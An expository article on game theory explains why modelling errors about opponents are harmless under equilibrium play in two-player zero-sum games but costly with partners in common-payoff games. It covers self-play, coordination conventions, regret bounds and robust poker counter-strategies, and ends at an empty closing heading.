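# The cost of misjudging opponents and partners in zero-sum and common-payoff games

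## What it means to misjudge an opponent or a partner

Players act on expectations of what the other players will do, and those expectations can be wrong. The harm this does depends on how the players' interests relate. In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess or two-player poker, one player's gain is the other's loss, and a player who follows an equilibrium strategy cannot be hurt by the opponent's mistakes. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward, and a partner's unexpected mistake can lose the team most of what it might have earned. This difference matters in machine learning because designers often train strong game-playing programs by having them play with copies of themselves, which leaves the programs with expectations that people do not always meet.

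*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) illustrates the contrast between zero-sum and common-payoff games with two small game trees. In each tree, an AI agent goes left or right, then a human does the same, and the agent expects the human to choose perfectly. In the zero-sum game, the agent wants the highest payoff and the human wants the lowest. Expecting the human's best reply to either move, the agent goes right for a payoff of 3, but the human errs and the agent receives 7. In the common-payoff game, both want the highest payoff. The agent goes left because they can both receive 8 if the human chooses correctly, but the human errs and they receive 1, the worst result in the tree. The agent overestimated the human in both games.

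The two trees are part of an explanation for why programs that learned Go, Dota or StarCraft by playing other programs did very well against human experts. The programs never met people in training, so human opponents should have presented them with unfamiliar situations. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the competitive nature of the games protected them. Programs had also done well alongside human teammates in Dota and Capture the Flag, which seems to count against this explanation, but the same paper suggests that those teams may have succeeded because of the program's individual ability, with little real coordination. The trees cannot settle the question because their payoffs are invented. They also don't define "cost", which requires some exact terms.

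### Policies, equilibria and guarantees

A policy, or strategy, specifies the probability that a player takes each action in every situation in a game. A co-player is any other player, opponent or partner. For two players with policies π₁ and π₂, let u₁(π₁, π₂) and u₂(π₁, π₂) be their average payoffs. The game is zero-sum if u₁ = −u₂ for every pair of policies, and common-payoff if u₁ = u₂ for every pair. The restriction to two players is essential to the idea of a zero-sum game, because any game becomes zero-sum if we add a dummy player whose actions change nothing and whose payoff is minus the sum of the others' payoffs (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, *Multiagent Systems*, 2009).

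An agent's co-player model is its prediction of a co-player's policy, and a modelling error is the difference between that prediction and the policy the co-player actually follows. Some designers supply the model explicitly, for instance by behaviour cloning, which trains a program to copy recorded human actions by supervised learning. The obvious way to use the model is to play a best response, a policy that earns the most against the predicted one.

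A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, each a best response to the rest. No player gains by changing policy alone. The definition assumes that the others keep to their part, however, and by itself it implies nothing about what a player earns when they do not. The security level is the quantity that covers this case: the most a player can guarantee whatever the others do, or

max over π₁ of (min over π₂ of u₁(π₁, π₂)).

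A policy that secures this amount is a maximin policy. An example in Shoham and Leyton-Brown shows that an equilibrium can give a player more than the best guarantee. Two drivers approach each other in a country without traffic rules, and each gets 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. "Both left" and "both right" are equilibria, and each gives both drivers 1. But a driver who always keeps left is guaranteed only 0. The best guarantee is ½ on average, which a driver gets by tossing a coin to choose a side.

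In two-player zero-sum games this gap disappears because of the minimax theorem, which goes back to von Neumann's *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928). Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a number, the value of the game, such that one player has a policy that earns at least this much on average against any opponent, and the opponent has a policy that concedes no more. In Shoham and Leyton-Brown's version, which uses Nash's later concept of equilibrium (1950), each player receives exactly its security level in any equilibrium. This is because the opponent in equilibrium earns as much as it can against the player's policy and, since the payoffs sum to zero, holds the player to the least that this policy can yield. Any other opponent therefore leaves the player with at least as much.

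Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of this ideal. It is the value of the game minus the policy's expected payoff against an opponent who plays the best response. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the value is 0. A player who shows each sign with probability one third has exploitability 0, and one who always shows rock has exploitability 1, because paper beats rock.

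In a common-payoff game, the natural benchmark is the joint optimum, the highest payoff the team can reach by coordinating. Policies that jointly reach it always form an equilibrium, because no player can improve on the maximum, but a player who follows one of these policies is not guaranteed any particular payoff if the others don't follow theirs. The same problem can arise outside pure team games. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) describes a game that is not zero-sum and has two equilibria. If the players aim for different equilibria half the time, each averages 1.75, less than the 2 that either could have guaranteed by playing cautiously.

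### Three ways to count the cost

Whether an opponent's mistakes help and a partner's mistakes hurt, as is usually said, depends on what the agent's payoff is compared with. Comparing it with the payoff the agent expected from its model gives the shortfall from expectation. Comparing it with what a best response to the actual co-player would have earned gives the agent's regret. The payoff can also be compared with a fixed benchmark, which is the value of the game in a zero-sum game and the joint optimum in a common-payoff game.

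| | Contest | Team task |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff | 3 | 8 |
| Received payoff | 7 | 1 |
| Shortfall from expectation | −4 | 7 |
| Loss against the benchmark | −4 (value of the game: 3) | 7 (joint optimum: 8) |
| Regret | depends on the branch not taken | depends on the branch not taken |

The slogan is about the shortfall, which is -4 in the contest, where the agent received 4 more than it expected, and 7 out of 8 in the team task. The loss against the benchmark is the same as the shortfall on these trees, but only because the agent expected perfect play, which is also the benchmark. Suppose instead that the agent in the contest had gone right in the hope of a blunder, expecting 7, and the human had replied correctly. The agent would have received 3, which is a shortfall of 4 but no loss against the value of the game. The measures can also differ in team tasks. An agent that has an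 accurate model of a weak partner and plays the best response to it has no shortfall on average and no regret, but the team may still end far below the joint optimum. Only a better partner, not a better model, might recover that part of the loss.

In the contest tree, the agent's regret depends on what this particular human would have done had the agent gone left. If the human would have made an even worse mistake there, the agent could have earned more than 7, so it has regret despite its windfall. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, a player who mixes evenly against someone who always shows rock earns 0, which is the value of the game, and so loses nothing against the benchmark. Paper would have earned 1, so the regret is 1. An equilibrium policy in a zero-sum game protects its player from losing by the opponent's mistakes, but doesn't guarantee that the player gains as much as possible from them.

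Low regret and safety can require opposite choices. Shoham and Leyton-Brown give a game in which one action yields either 100 or slightly less than 1, depending on the co-player, and the other yields 2 or 1. The second action is the maximin choice because its worst payoff is 1, but it exposes the player to a regret of 98 if the co-player makes the 100 available. The first action risks a regret of only the small amount by which its low payoff falls short of 1. Which choice is sensible depends on whether the player has reason to think the co-player is malicious, and a partner who shares the player's payoff is not.

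### The model that self-play builds in

Self-play means training an agent by having it play with copies of itself. In *GameSmith* (2026), a recent application to two-player turn-based games, a single policy plays both sides, and each side learns in turn while the other's moves are treated as a fixed part of the environment. The agent therefore gets better at responding to one specific co-player, its own current copy. In this sense it "expects" others to act as it would, even though nobody writes a co-player model for it and the program need not contain a forecast. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) attributes the inflexibility of such agents to the fact that they "only ever need to coordinate with themselves".

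In a zero-sum game, an agent's built-in expectation that its opponent will play like a copy of itself ought to do little harm. In training, the copy earns its reward by exploiting the agent's weaknesses, which gives the agent an incentive to fix them. According to Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, self-play finds a Nash equilibrium if it converges, and by the minimax theorem an equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game is also a maximin policy. Such a policy guarantees a minimum expected payoff against any opponent, including people and others the agent never met in training. But self-play may not converge, and a program that stops short of equilibrium may have weaknesses that its copies never found.

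Self-play in a team task can also converge to an equilibrium, but the theorem gives no guarantee there. The copy in the other seat is rewarded for adapting to the learner's habits, however peculiar they are. The objectives reflect this difference. *GameSmith* has to score each seat separately, because the return averaged over both seats of a zero-sum game is always zero, whereas Hu and colleagues write cooperative self-play as a single maximisation over both policies. This produces two policies fitted to each other. If one of them is paired with an unfamiliar partner, training guarantees no more than the lowest payoff in the game.

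### Partners who play worse and partners who play differently

A stranger may not play as the agent expects, either because they play badly or because they play well in a different way. These two separate sources of error appear in most of the experiments on cooperative agents.

Carroll and colleagues give an example of a less skilled partner from a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which players cook and serve soup together. The human stands near the plates and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that is not yet full. The layout favours having the human add an onion to the pot and the agent plate and deliver the soup. But the human appears to be going for a plate. An agent that expects optimal play will assume that the human is about to turn round for the onion, and will carry on towards its own plates, so both go for plates and nobody fills the pot.

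The other source of error is a difference in convention. A convention is one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, and it works only if all partners use it. Strouse and colleagues give the example of two agents who meet head-on and can pass each other on either side. Other conventions are much less natural. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game whose players cannot see their own cards and rely on hints from others, some trained agents came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. Carroll and colleagues remark that no human would immediately understand this. A human partner who misses the message is not necessarily a poor player.

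Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game of ten identical levers. Two players each pull one without consulting, and both score 1 if they chose the same lever and 0 if not. An agent trained by self-play settles on one lever and scores 1 with its copy every time, which is the best possible score. Cross-play tests pair agents from separate training runs. If each run settles on a lever at random, the two agents agree one time in ten. Neither agent lacks skill, and more practice with its own copy would not help. When they disagree they score 0, although either could guarantee an average of 0.1 with any partner by pulling a lever at random. That guaranteed average is the player's security level, and an equilibrium policy can earn less than it here. The minimax theorem rules this out in two-player zero-sum games.

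Conventions of this kind cannot hurt an equilibrium player in a two-player zero-sum game. Such a game may have many equilibria, but they all give a player the same payoff, and the player can take its policy from one while the opponent takes a policy from another. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* lists this as an advantage of maximin play, since the player receives at least the security level whichever maximin strategy the opponent adopts. An unskilled opponent can only increase that payoff. In a team task, an agent has to be ready for both unfamiliar conventions and low skill, and preparing for one does not prepare it for the other. Strouse and colleagues therefore vary the two separately in their training partners, using independent self-play runs for different conventions and saved copies from earlier stages of each run for different levels of skill.

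## One payoff table played as a contest and as a team task

An opponent's mistakes cannot hurt a player who follows an equilibrium policy, and a partner's mistakes cannot help one. Both statements follow from a single inequality. Let the agent be player 1, and suppose that the policies π₁* and π₂* form a Nash equilibrium. By definition, the other player gains nothing by switching to any other policy π₂′:

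u₂(π₁*, π₂′) ≤ u₂(π₁*, π₂*).

This concerns only the other player's payoff. What happens to the agent depends on how the two payoffs are related. In a zero-sum game u₁ = −u₂, which reverses the inequality:

u₁(π₁*, π₂′) ≥ u₁(π₁*, π₂*).

In a common-payoff game u₁ = u₂, and the direction stays the same:

u₁(π₁*, π₂′) ≤ u₁(π₁*, π₂*).

So if the other player departs from the equilibrium, the agent's average payoff cannot fall in the zero-sum game and cannot rise in the common-payoff game. The inequality holds for every π₂′, so it doesn't matter whether the departure is a blunder or an unfamiliar convention.

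Both results require the agent to keep its own policy fixed at an equilibrium policy. An agent that abandons π₁* to exploit a perceived weakness gives up the protection, because the inequality is guaranteed only for π₁*. The results also allow for no change, and in some games an opponent's mistake makes no difference to an equilibrium player.

### The same numbers in two games

In the following table, the agent chooses a row and the other player chooses a column at the same time. Each entry is the agent's payoff. The other player receives the negative of that entry in the contest and the same entry in the team task.

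| | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| Row A | 10 | 0 |
| Row B | 4 | 6 |

Suppose the agent plays row A with probability p. It earns 4 + 6p on average against column A and 6 − 6p against column B. Raising p increases the first average and decreases the second, so the agent maximizes its worst-case average by making them equal, at p = 1/6. It then earns an average of 5 against either column, and therefore against any mixture of the two. Its security level is 5 in both games, because the calculation uses only the agent's own payoffs.

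In the contest, the opponent can hold the agent to 5 by tossing a fair coin to choose a column, so 5 is also the value of the game. The team task has three equilibria. The players can both choose A and receive 10, which is the joint optimum, both choose B and receive 6, or use the two mixtures from the contest and receive 5. If the partner alone switches column, the payoff falls from 10 to 0 in the first equilibrium and from 6 to 4 in the second. In the third, the payoff stays at 5 however the partner chooses a column.

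The agent's safe mix also earns exactly 5 in the contest, whichever column the opponent plays. An opponent who always plays column A makes a serious mistake, since row A would earn the agent 10, but the agent gains nothing from this mistake while it keeps to its mix. To profit, it has to predict the mistake and change its policy. Ganzfried and Sun (2016) argue in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* that this is worth attempting even in two-player zero-sum games.

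Other mistakes by the opponent benefit the agent even if it does not model the opponent. Suppose the contest has a third column, C, which gives the agent 12 in row A and 8 in row B. Column C is worse for the opponent than A or B whatever the agent does, so a competent opponent never plays it and the value of the game is still 5. If the opponent plays it by mistake, the safe mix earns 12 × 1/6 + 8 × 5/6, or about 8.67. An equilibrium policy earns more than the value of the game only when the opponent takes actions that are not best replies to it. In the team task, column C would be the partner's best choice and would raise the joint optimum to 12.

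### Acting on a wrong model

Suppose the agent gives up the safe mix and plays a best response to a model of the other player. The model assigns column A probability 0.9, but the other player chooses it with probability 0.2. The table below shows the agent's average payoffs for these and some other probabilities.

| Probability of column A | Row A | Row B | Safe mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
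| 0.2 (actual) | 2 | 5.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.9 (predicted) | 9 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 5 |

The agent plays row A, expecting 9, and gets 2. Row B would have earned 5.6. In both the contest and the team task, the shortfall from expectation is therefore 7 and the regret is 3.6. Only the loss against the benchmark differs. The agent ends 3 below the value of the contest and 8 below the joint optimum of the team task.

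In the contest, the agent earns less than the value of the game even though the opponent is making a mistake. The opponent chooses column A too rarely, so the agent could earn 5.6, and the opponent's policy has an exploitability of 0.6. This result is consistent with the inequality, which does not apply here because always playing row A is not an equilibrium policy in the contest.

A large modelling error need not cause regret. If the other player had chosen column A with probability 0.6, the agent would have earned 6 instead of the expected 9, but row A would still have been the better choice. In this table, an error causes regret only if the predicted and actual probabilities are on opposite sides of ½.

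### How much regret a modelling error can cause

Row B was worth 1.4 more than the model predicted and row A was worth 7 less, for a combined error of 8.4. Row A was ahead by 4.8 in the model, so the regret is 8.4 − 4.8 = 3.6. The same calculation gives a limit on regret in any game.

Let m be the policy that the agent predicts and t the policy that the other player actually follows. Let a be the agent's best response to m, and b its best response to t. The agent plays a, so its regret is u₁(b, t) − u₁(a, t). Adding and subtracting the payoffs that the model predicts for a and b turns this into

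[u₁(b, t) − u₁(b, m)] + [u₁(b, m) − u₁(a, m)] + [u₁(a, m) − u₁(a, t)].

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because a is the best response to m. Each of the other brackets compares the payoffs of one policy under two descriptions of the other player. The difference between the descriptions can be measured by their total variation distance d, which is the share of probability that one would have to move to turn m into t. In the example, d is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If the payoffs span a range R, moving a share d of the probability changes the average payoff by at most Rd. Each of the two brackets is therefore at most Rd, and

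regret ≤ 2Rd.

Each step is standard. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses the same limit on the change in an average, in slightly different notation. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) use the argument with the brackets to show that an agent that optimises its behaviour in an inaccurate model of its environment loses at most twice the error in the predicted value of a policy. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024) similarly shows that if a player's belief is within ε of the truth, the player's choice is within 2ε of the best one.

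The bound is often loose. In the worked example it is 2 × 10 × 0.7 = 14, which is useless because the regret can never exceed the range of 10. The bound is informative only when d is less than ½. But the factor of 2 is necessary in general, as the two-driver game shows. Payoffs in that game range from 0 to 1. Suppose the agent thinks the other driver is equally likely to choose either side, and keeps left. If the other driver actually keeps left with probability 0.4, the agent earns 0.4 but could have earned 0.6 by keeping right. The regret is 0.2, exactly 2Rd for an error of 0.1. The regret would be the same if the other driver were trying to cause a collision.

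The proof does not use u₂, so the bound is the same for contests and team tasks. An agent that plays a best response is equally sensitive to a given modelling error in both, provided its own payoffs are the same. Ganzfried and Sun reach a similar conclusion about opponents, finding that if the model is only slightly wrong, even a full best response to it "will do only slightly worse". They also warn that a full best response can be very exploitable if the model is badly wrong, and poker researchers have developed methods that limit this risk.

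The bound also doesn't determine how large the error is likely to be, which may differ between the two games. An opponent has a reason to mislead the agent. Ganzfried and Sun describe a poker player who begins very conservatively and turns aggressive once the other player starts to exploit this. A partner who misled the agent in this way would reduce its own payoff. Partners can still be unintentionally hard to predict, and an agent can learn only so much about them during play.

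### Errors over many moves

Most games have many moves, and small errors about each move can add up. Suppose the other player makes H moves, and in every situation the predicted and actual probabilities of its next move are at most d apart. After one move, the predicted and actual courses of the game still overlap in at least 1 − d of their probability. Each further move preserves at least that fraction of the remaining overlap, so at least (1 − d)ᴴ remains at the end. The distance between the two distributions over complete games is therefore at most 1 − (1 − d)ᴴ, which is never more than Hd. If R is the range of the total payoff, the regret is at most 2RHd.

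Lobel and Parr use this overlap to improve on the simulation lemma, a standard result about how much an inaccurate model distorts predicted payoffs. The lemma adds up the errors from each move, which works well while the total is small. With an error of 0.01 at each of 20 moves, the sum is 0.2 and the overlap argument gives 0.18. With an error of 0.05 at each move, the sum reaches 1, the largest distance possible, while the overlap argument gives 0.64.

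The horizon matters more if the players earn something at every step, because R then also grows with the length of the game. Suppose a task has 20 steps worth up to one point each, and the model's only error is 0.05 in predicting where each step leads. The older bound allows a regret of 19 points out of 20, and Lobel and Parr's finite-horizon bound allows about 14.3. These are worst cases, and an actual agent may lose much less. Lobel and Parr prove that their bound for discounted rewards, where later rewards count for less, cannot be improved. *Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* takes this as a sign that reducing the loss will require better training objectives rather than sharper analysis.

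*Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts* (2021) analyzes an agent's payoff by separating errors about the environment from differences in the other agents' policies. *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction* (2020) considers an agent that learns to predict how others influence its part of the environment, then computes an exact best response to those approximate predictions.

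It is hard to make the model nearly right in every situation. A designer may have recorded how people play with each other, but an agent trained on those records can lead people into situations that are rare in them. The model's error can be large in those situations even if its average error on the records is small.

### What the safe fallback is worth

An agent that doubts its model of the other player can return to the safe mix, which earns 5 in both games. In the contest, 5 is the most a competent opponent would allow. Against the opponent who plays column A with probability 0.2, the safe mix earns 0.6 less than a perfectly informed best response. The agent gives up more in the team task, where the joint optimum is 10. With a partner who reliably chooses column A, the safe mix earns 5 instead of 10.

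An accurate model of the other player is therefore worth more in the team task than in the contest. If the other player chooses column A with probability q, the best response earns the larger of 10q and 6 − 2q. This is lowest at q = ½, where it is 5, and highest at q = 1, where it is 10. A competent opponent chooses q = ½, so an agent that models it accurately earns no more than it would with the safe mix. A partner who aims for the joint optimum chooses q = 1, and an agent that models this partner accurately earns 5 more than it would with the safe mix.

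The gap between the security level and the joint optimum can be much larger. If the lever game had a hundred levers instead of ten, a player could guarantee only 0.01, while the joint optimum would still be 1.

An agent in a team task therefore often has to rely on its partner to some degree. How reliable the partner must be depends on how bad failure would be. In the worked table, row A is the better choice if the partner plays column A more than half the time. If the entry for row A and column B were −40 instead of 0, row A would be better only if the partner played column A more than about 88% of the time. The best joint payoff would still be 10, but a sensible agent would try for it with fewer partners.

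### Pessimistic models

Whether an agent does better or worse than it expected depends on its model of the other player as well as on the game. In both of Carroll and colleagues' game trees, the agent expects the human to play perfectly. In the contest, it therefore "plans for the worst case", since perfect play is the worst an opponent can do to it. In the team task, the same assumption is the most optimistic one possible.

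An agent in a team task can also plan for the worst. If it plays row B in the worked table, it earns at least 4, and it earns 6 if its partner plays column B. But 6 is still 4 below the joint optimum. Pessimism can also cause more regret than optimism. Suppose the agent predicts column A with probability 0.4 and therefore plays row B, but the partner always plays column A. The agent earns 4 when it could have earned 10, so its regret is 6, compared with 3.6 for the agent that trusted its partner too much.

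### More than two players and mixed motives

The argument for zero-sum games fails with three or more players. If three players' payoffs sum to zero, one player's mistake must benefit the other two combined, but not necessarily each of them. A mistake might change the payoffs from 0, 0 and 0 to −1, −1 and 2, so another player loses as much as the one who made it. Ganzfried and Sun note that an equilibrium strategy has no performance guarantee in such games if the opponents follow a different equilibrium or none. Seven-player Diplomacy provides evidence of how much this matters in practice.

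In a common-payoff game with several partners, one partner who departs alone from an equilibrium cannot raise the payoff. Two partners who depart together can raise it by moving the team to a better result, unless the equilibrium is already the joint optimum.

Many two-player games are neither zero-sum nor common-payoff. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, split any such game into a shared half and an opposed half:

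u₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/2 + (u₁ − u₂)/2, and u₂ = (u₁ + u₂)/2 − (u₁ − u₂)/2.

The first term is the same for both players, so on its own it is a common-payoff game. The second has opposite signs for the two players, so it is a zero-sum game. If the other player makes a mistake, the agent's payoff changes by the sum of the changes in the two terms, and the other player's payoff changes by their difference. The equilibrium condition implies that the difference cannot be positive, but it does not determine the sign of the sum.

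In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1. If both choose the same place, they split the customers equally. The table lists vendor 1's earnings first.

| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 at the airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
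| Vendor 1 at the beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Each vendor earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so in equilibrium both go there. If vendor 2 goes to the airport by mistake, it loses $20 and vendor 1 gains $300. The shared half rises by 140 and the opposed half by 160 in vendor 1's favour. But if vendor 1 is already at the airport, the same mistake by vendor 2 reduces vendor 1's earnings from $240 to $120, because the shared half falls by 140 while the opposed half moves only 20 in vendor 1's favour.

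Kalai and Kalai assign a value to the whole game by adding the joint optimum of the shared half, 340 for each vendor, to the minimax value of the opposed half, 100 for vendor 1 and −100 for vendor 2. The totals are 440 and 240. Vendor 2 cannot achieve both parts by choosing a place, since the joint optimum requires it to go to the airport and its best policy in the opposed half is to go to the beach. To get these values, the vendors need a binding agreement under which vendor 2 goes to the airport and vendor 1 pays it $160. The method therefore applies only where players can make such agreements and payments. Kalai and Kalai note in the longer *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011) that the split works for any number of players, but the minimax value exists only for two.

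### Unilaterally competitive games

The protection that equilibrium play gives in two-player zero-sum games extends to some other games, including some with many players. *Unilaterally competitive games* (Kats and Thisse, 1992) introduced a class of games in which a player who changes strategy alone gains if and only if all the others lose, though the payoffs need not sum to zero. *Optimal Strategies in n-Person Unilaterally Competitive Games* (De Wolf, 1999) proved that an equilibrium strategy in such a game guarantees the player at least the equilibrium payoff, whatever the others do.

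For two players, the proof restates the inequality from the start of this section. If the opponent had a strategy that reduced the agent's payoff below the equilibrium level, that strategy would also increase the opponent's own payoff, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium. De Wolf extends the result to any number of players by induction, so it holds even if several of them depart from the equilibrium together. Iimura (2017) explains the result differently in *Unilaterally competitive games with more than two players*. Once the agent's strategy is fixed, any other player who improves its own payoff reduces the agent's, so the others act like a single opponent in a two-player zero-sum game.

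De Wolf's theorem also covers a slightly wider class of games, in which a move that benefits one player may leave some of the others unaffected. In one of his examples, three shops sell the same product, and each can charge 89, 95 or 99. All customers buy from the cheapest shop, and shops that tie for the lowest price share the customers equally. In equilibrium, all three charge 89 and each takes in 29.7. If one shop charges 95 by mistake, it sells nothing and the other two take in 44.5 each. If two shops make this mistake, the third takes in 89. A shop that keeps to the equilibrium price cannot lose from its competitors' mistakes, even though the game has three players and their total takings vary.

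These results are useful only if an equilibrium exists. Two-player games in this class do not always have one unless players can randomise, but Iimura proved that games in the class with more than two players always have one. However, few games remain unilaterally competitive when players can randomise. De Wolf gives a game for three players, with two strategies each, that meets the definition only without randomisation. The guarantee still holds in this game, because a player who keeps to the equilibrium strategy receives at least 2 against every combination of the others' strategies, and the same is true on average if the others randomise.

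In De Wolf's game, each player receives 2 in equilibrium. A player who keeps to the equilibrium strategy receives 3 or 7 if one of the others departs from it, depending on which one, and 6 if both do. If all three abandon their equilibrium strategies, each receives 5. This result is hard to sustain, because any one of them could then return to the equilibrium strategy and receive 6. Caution can therefore leave everyone with less than half of what they could have earned together, even in a game where other players' mistakes never hurt a cautious player.

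## Poker: acting on a wrong model of an opponent

Poker players who give up the protection of equilibrium play can win more from weak opponents. One event in the annual computer poker competition ranked programs by their total winnings. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) reports that in two successive years the winner lost to some opponents but took enough from the weakest ones to finish first. To win this way, a program needs a model of its opponent and a policy that exploits the modeled opponent's weaknesses. If the model is wrong, that policy can lose to opponents that an equilibrium policy would have beaten.

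### What a best response wins and loses

In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) measured the gains and losses in two-player limit Texas hold'em. Each player holds two private cards and shares five public ones, and over four rounds of betting the players fold, call or raise by a fixed amount. The game has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states, too many to compute a best response directly, so the researchers used a smaller version with about 6 × 10⁹ states that treats similar hands as identical.

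Frequentist best response models a target program by counting its actions. The target plays about five million hands against a program that calls and raises with equal probability, which leads the target into a wide range of situations. For each of the target's decisions, the method finds the matching situation in a smaller version of the game and records whether the target folded, called or raised. The observed frequencies become the model. Where the target never reached a situation, the model assumes that it would call. The method then computes a best response to the model in the smaller game and plays it in the full one.

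The researchers built responses to seven programs. Each response played all seven and CFR5, a program that plays close to equilibrium. The table gives average winnings in millibets per hand, where a millibet is one thousandth of the bet in the first two rounds. A player who folds every hand loses 750 millibets per hand. The restricted responses, explained below, are more cautious.

| Program modelled | Best response against it | Restricted response against it | CFR5 against it | Best response, average over all eight | Restricted response, average over all eight |
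|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | 85 | 36 | −129 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | 234 | 123 | −14 | 57 |
| A60 | 2170 | 582 | 93 | −142 | 78 |
| A80 | 1048 | 293 | 41 | −148 | 46 |
| S1239 | 106 | 111 | 70 | 3 | 59 |
| S1399 | 118 | 112 | 68 | −11 | 58 |
| S2298 | 33 | 31 | 17 | 2 | 54 |

Every best response beat its intended opponent by more than CFR5 did. The difference was largest against A60, a failed earlier experiment with obvious weaknesses. CFR5 won 93 millibets per hand from A60 and the best response won 2,170, so CFR5's regret was at least 2,077. CFR5 was in no danger of losing to A60, but it won less than a twentieth of what the best response did.

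Against other opponents, the best responses mostly lost. The response to A60 lost to all seven of the others, by between 305 and 701 millibets per hand, and its average over all eight was negative despite its large win against A60. The other six best responses all lost to A60, one of them by 557. Acting on a wrong model, they scored well below the value of the game against an opponent that plays very badly. CFR5, which did not model any opponent, beat all seven programs and averaged 56.

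Even a small modelling error reduced winnings. S1239 and S1399 came from running the same method on the same simplified game, and differed only in how long it ran. The response built for S1399 won 75 against S1239, while the response built for S1239 won 106.

### Hedging against a wrong model

The simplest compromise is to choose at random before each hand, playing the best response with probability p and an equilibrium policy otherwise. Johanson and Bowling use this as a baseline. A higher p raises both the gain against the modelled opponent and the exploitability, in fixed proportion.

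In some games, a player can reduce their regret when a belief is right only by risking more regret when it is wrong. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and the first player wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose the first player believes that the opponent will show heads. Showing heads gives a regret of 0 if the belief is right and 2 if the opponent shows tails. Mixing evenly gives a regret of 1 in both cases. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) proves that a player whose regret is at most 1 − λ when the belief is right must risk a regret of at least 1 + λ when it is wrong.

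A poker policy consists of many separate decisions, and some departures from equilibrium gain a lot while risking little. In *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, McCracken and Bowling (2004) proposed capping the possible loss, relative to a safe value, at ε. The player then chooses the policy that earns the most against the model while staying within that limit. This gives the best possible trade-off between gain and risk if the model is right, but the computation was practical only for games as small as Rock, Paper, Scissors.

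Johanson and colleagues found a way to compute such policies in poker, called restricted Nash response. It starts with a model of the opponent and a number p, which expresses how far the agent trusts the model. They then modify the game so that, at the start of each hand, a chance event hidden from the agent forces the opponent to follow the model with probability p and otherwise leaves it free to play as it likes. An equilibrium of this modified game gives the agent a policy that profits from the model while guarding against an opponent who departs from it. A designer who knows an old version of a rival program, and expects the new version to play three quarters of its hands the same way, would set p to 0.75.

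When p is 0, the result is an equilibrium policy of the original game, and when p is 1, it is a full best response to the model. For any p above 0, Johanson and colleagues prove that no other policy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model. When the opponent is free, it minimizes the agent's winnings, so the agent earns the value of the game minus the agent's exploitability, ε. Any other policy with exploitability of at most ε would earn at least as much against the same free opponent. If it also earned more against the model, it would earn more in the modified game overall, which is impossible because the agent's policy is already a best response there.

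The researchers varied p, the level of trust in the model, and plotted the gain against the model alongside the exploitability of the response. The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. At the far end, a full best response is exploitable for several thousand millibets per hand, many times what a player loses by always folding. Lowering p slightly from there removes most of the exploitability and keeps most of the gain.

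For the results in the table, they chose p so that each restricted response was exploitable for about 100 millibets per hand. The restricted response to A60 won 582 from its target instead of 2,170, but its worst loss to any other program was 45 instead of 701. All seven restricted responses lost slightly to CFR5, and only four averaged more than CFR5 over the whole field. Restricted responses therefore help most when the agent has some idea of whom it is facing.

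In a further experiment, a program chose among four responses during a 1,000-hand match, based on their results so far. Two of its opponents were competition programs that other teams had developed independently. The program won more from these two than CFR5 did when it chose among restricted responses, but it did poorly against them when it chose among full best responses.

### Trusting the model only where there is evidence

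The restricted Nash response applies one level of trust, p, to the whole model, even though a model built from observed hands is accurate in some situations and mostly guesswork in others. Johanson and Bowling tested this on an opponent like Orange, an overly aggressive program that was still close to equilibrium. No response within the simplified game could win more than 28 millibets per hand from it. With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, raising p made the response both more exploitable and less profitable against the real opponent, because the response had fitted errors in the model.

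The source of the observations also mattered. A million hands of the opponent playing against itself were useless for building a restricted Nash response. In self-play, the opponent avoided many of the situations that the response would later lead it into, and where the model had no data, it assumed the opponent would call.

Johanson and Bowling's alternative, data biased response, sets the level of trust in the model separately for each situation. In one version, trust is zero where there are no observations and rises steadily to a chosen maximum at ten observations. Where the model has no data, the opponent in the modified game can choose whatever play hurts the agent most, so the agent stays cautious there. With only 100 or 1,000 observed hands, this method gained very little, but below full trust it also became only marginally more exploitable. It could also use self-play data. A version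 that relied on the model after a single observation still fitted the model's errors, so the default assumption about calling was only part of the problem.

Ganzfried and Sun recommend replacing the single estimate of the opponent's policy with a probability distribution over many possible policies. This accounts for uncertainty but doesn't by itself make the agent cautious. Johanson and Bowling point out that an agent maximizing its expected payoff on the next hand will still play a best response to one policy, the average of the distribution. That average depends on the agent's initial beliefs, which may be wrong. One version of data biased response is equivalent to considering a set of initial beliefs and preparing for the worst of them.

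### Risking only what the opponent has given away

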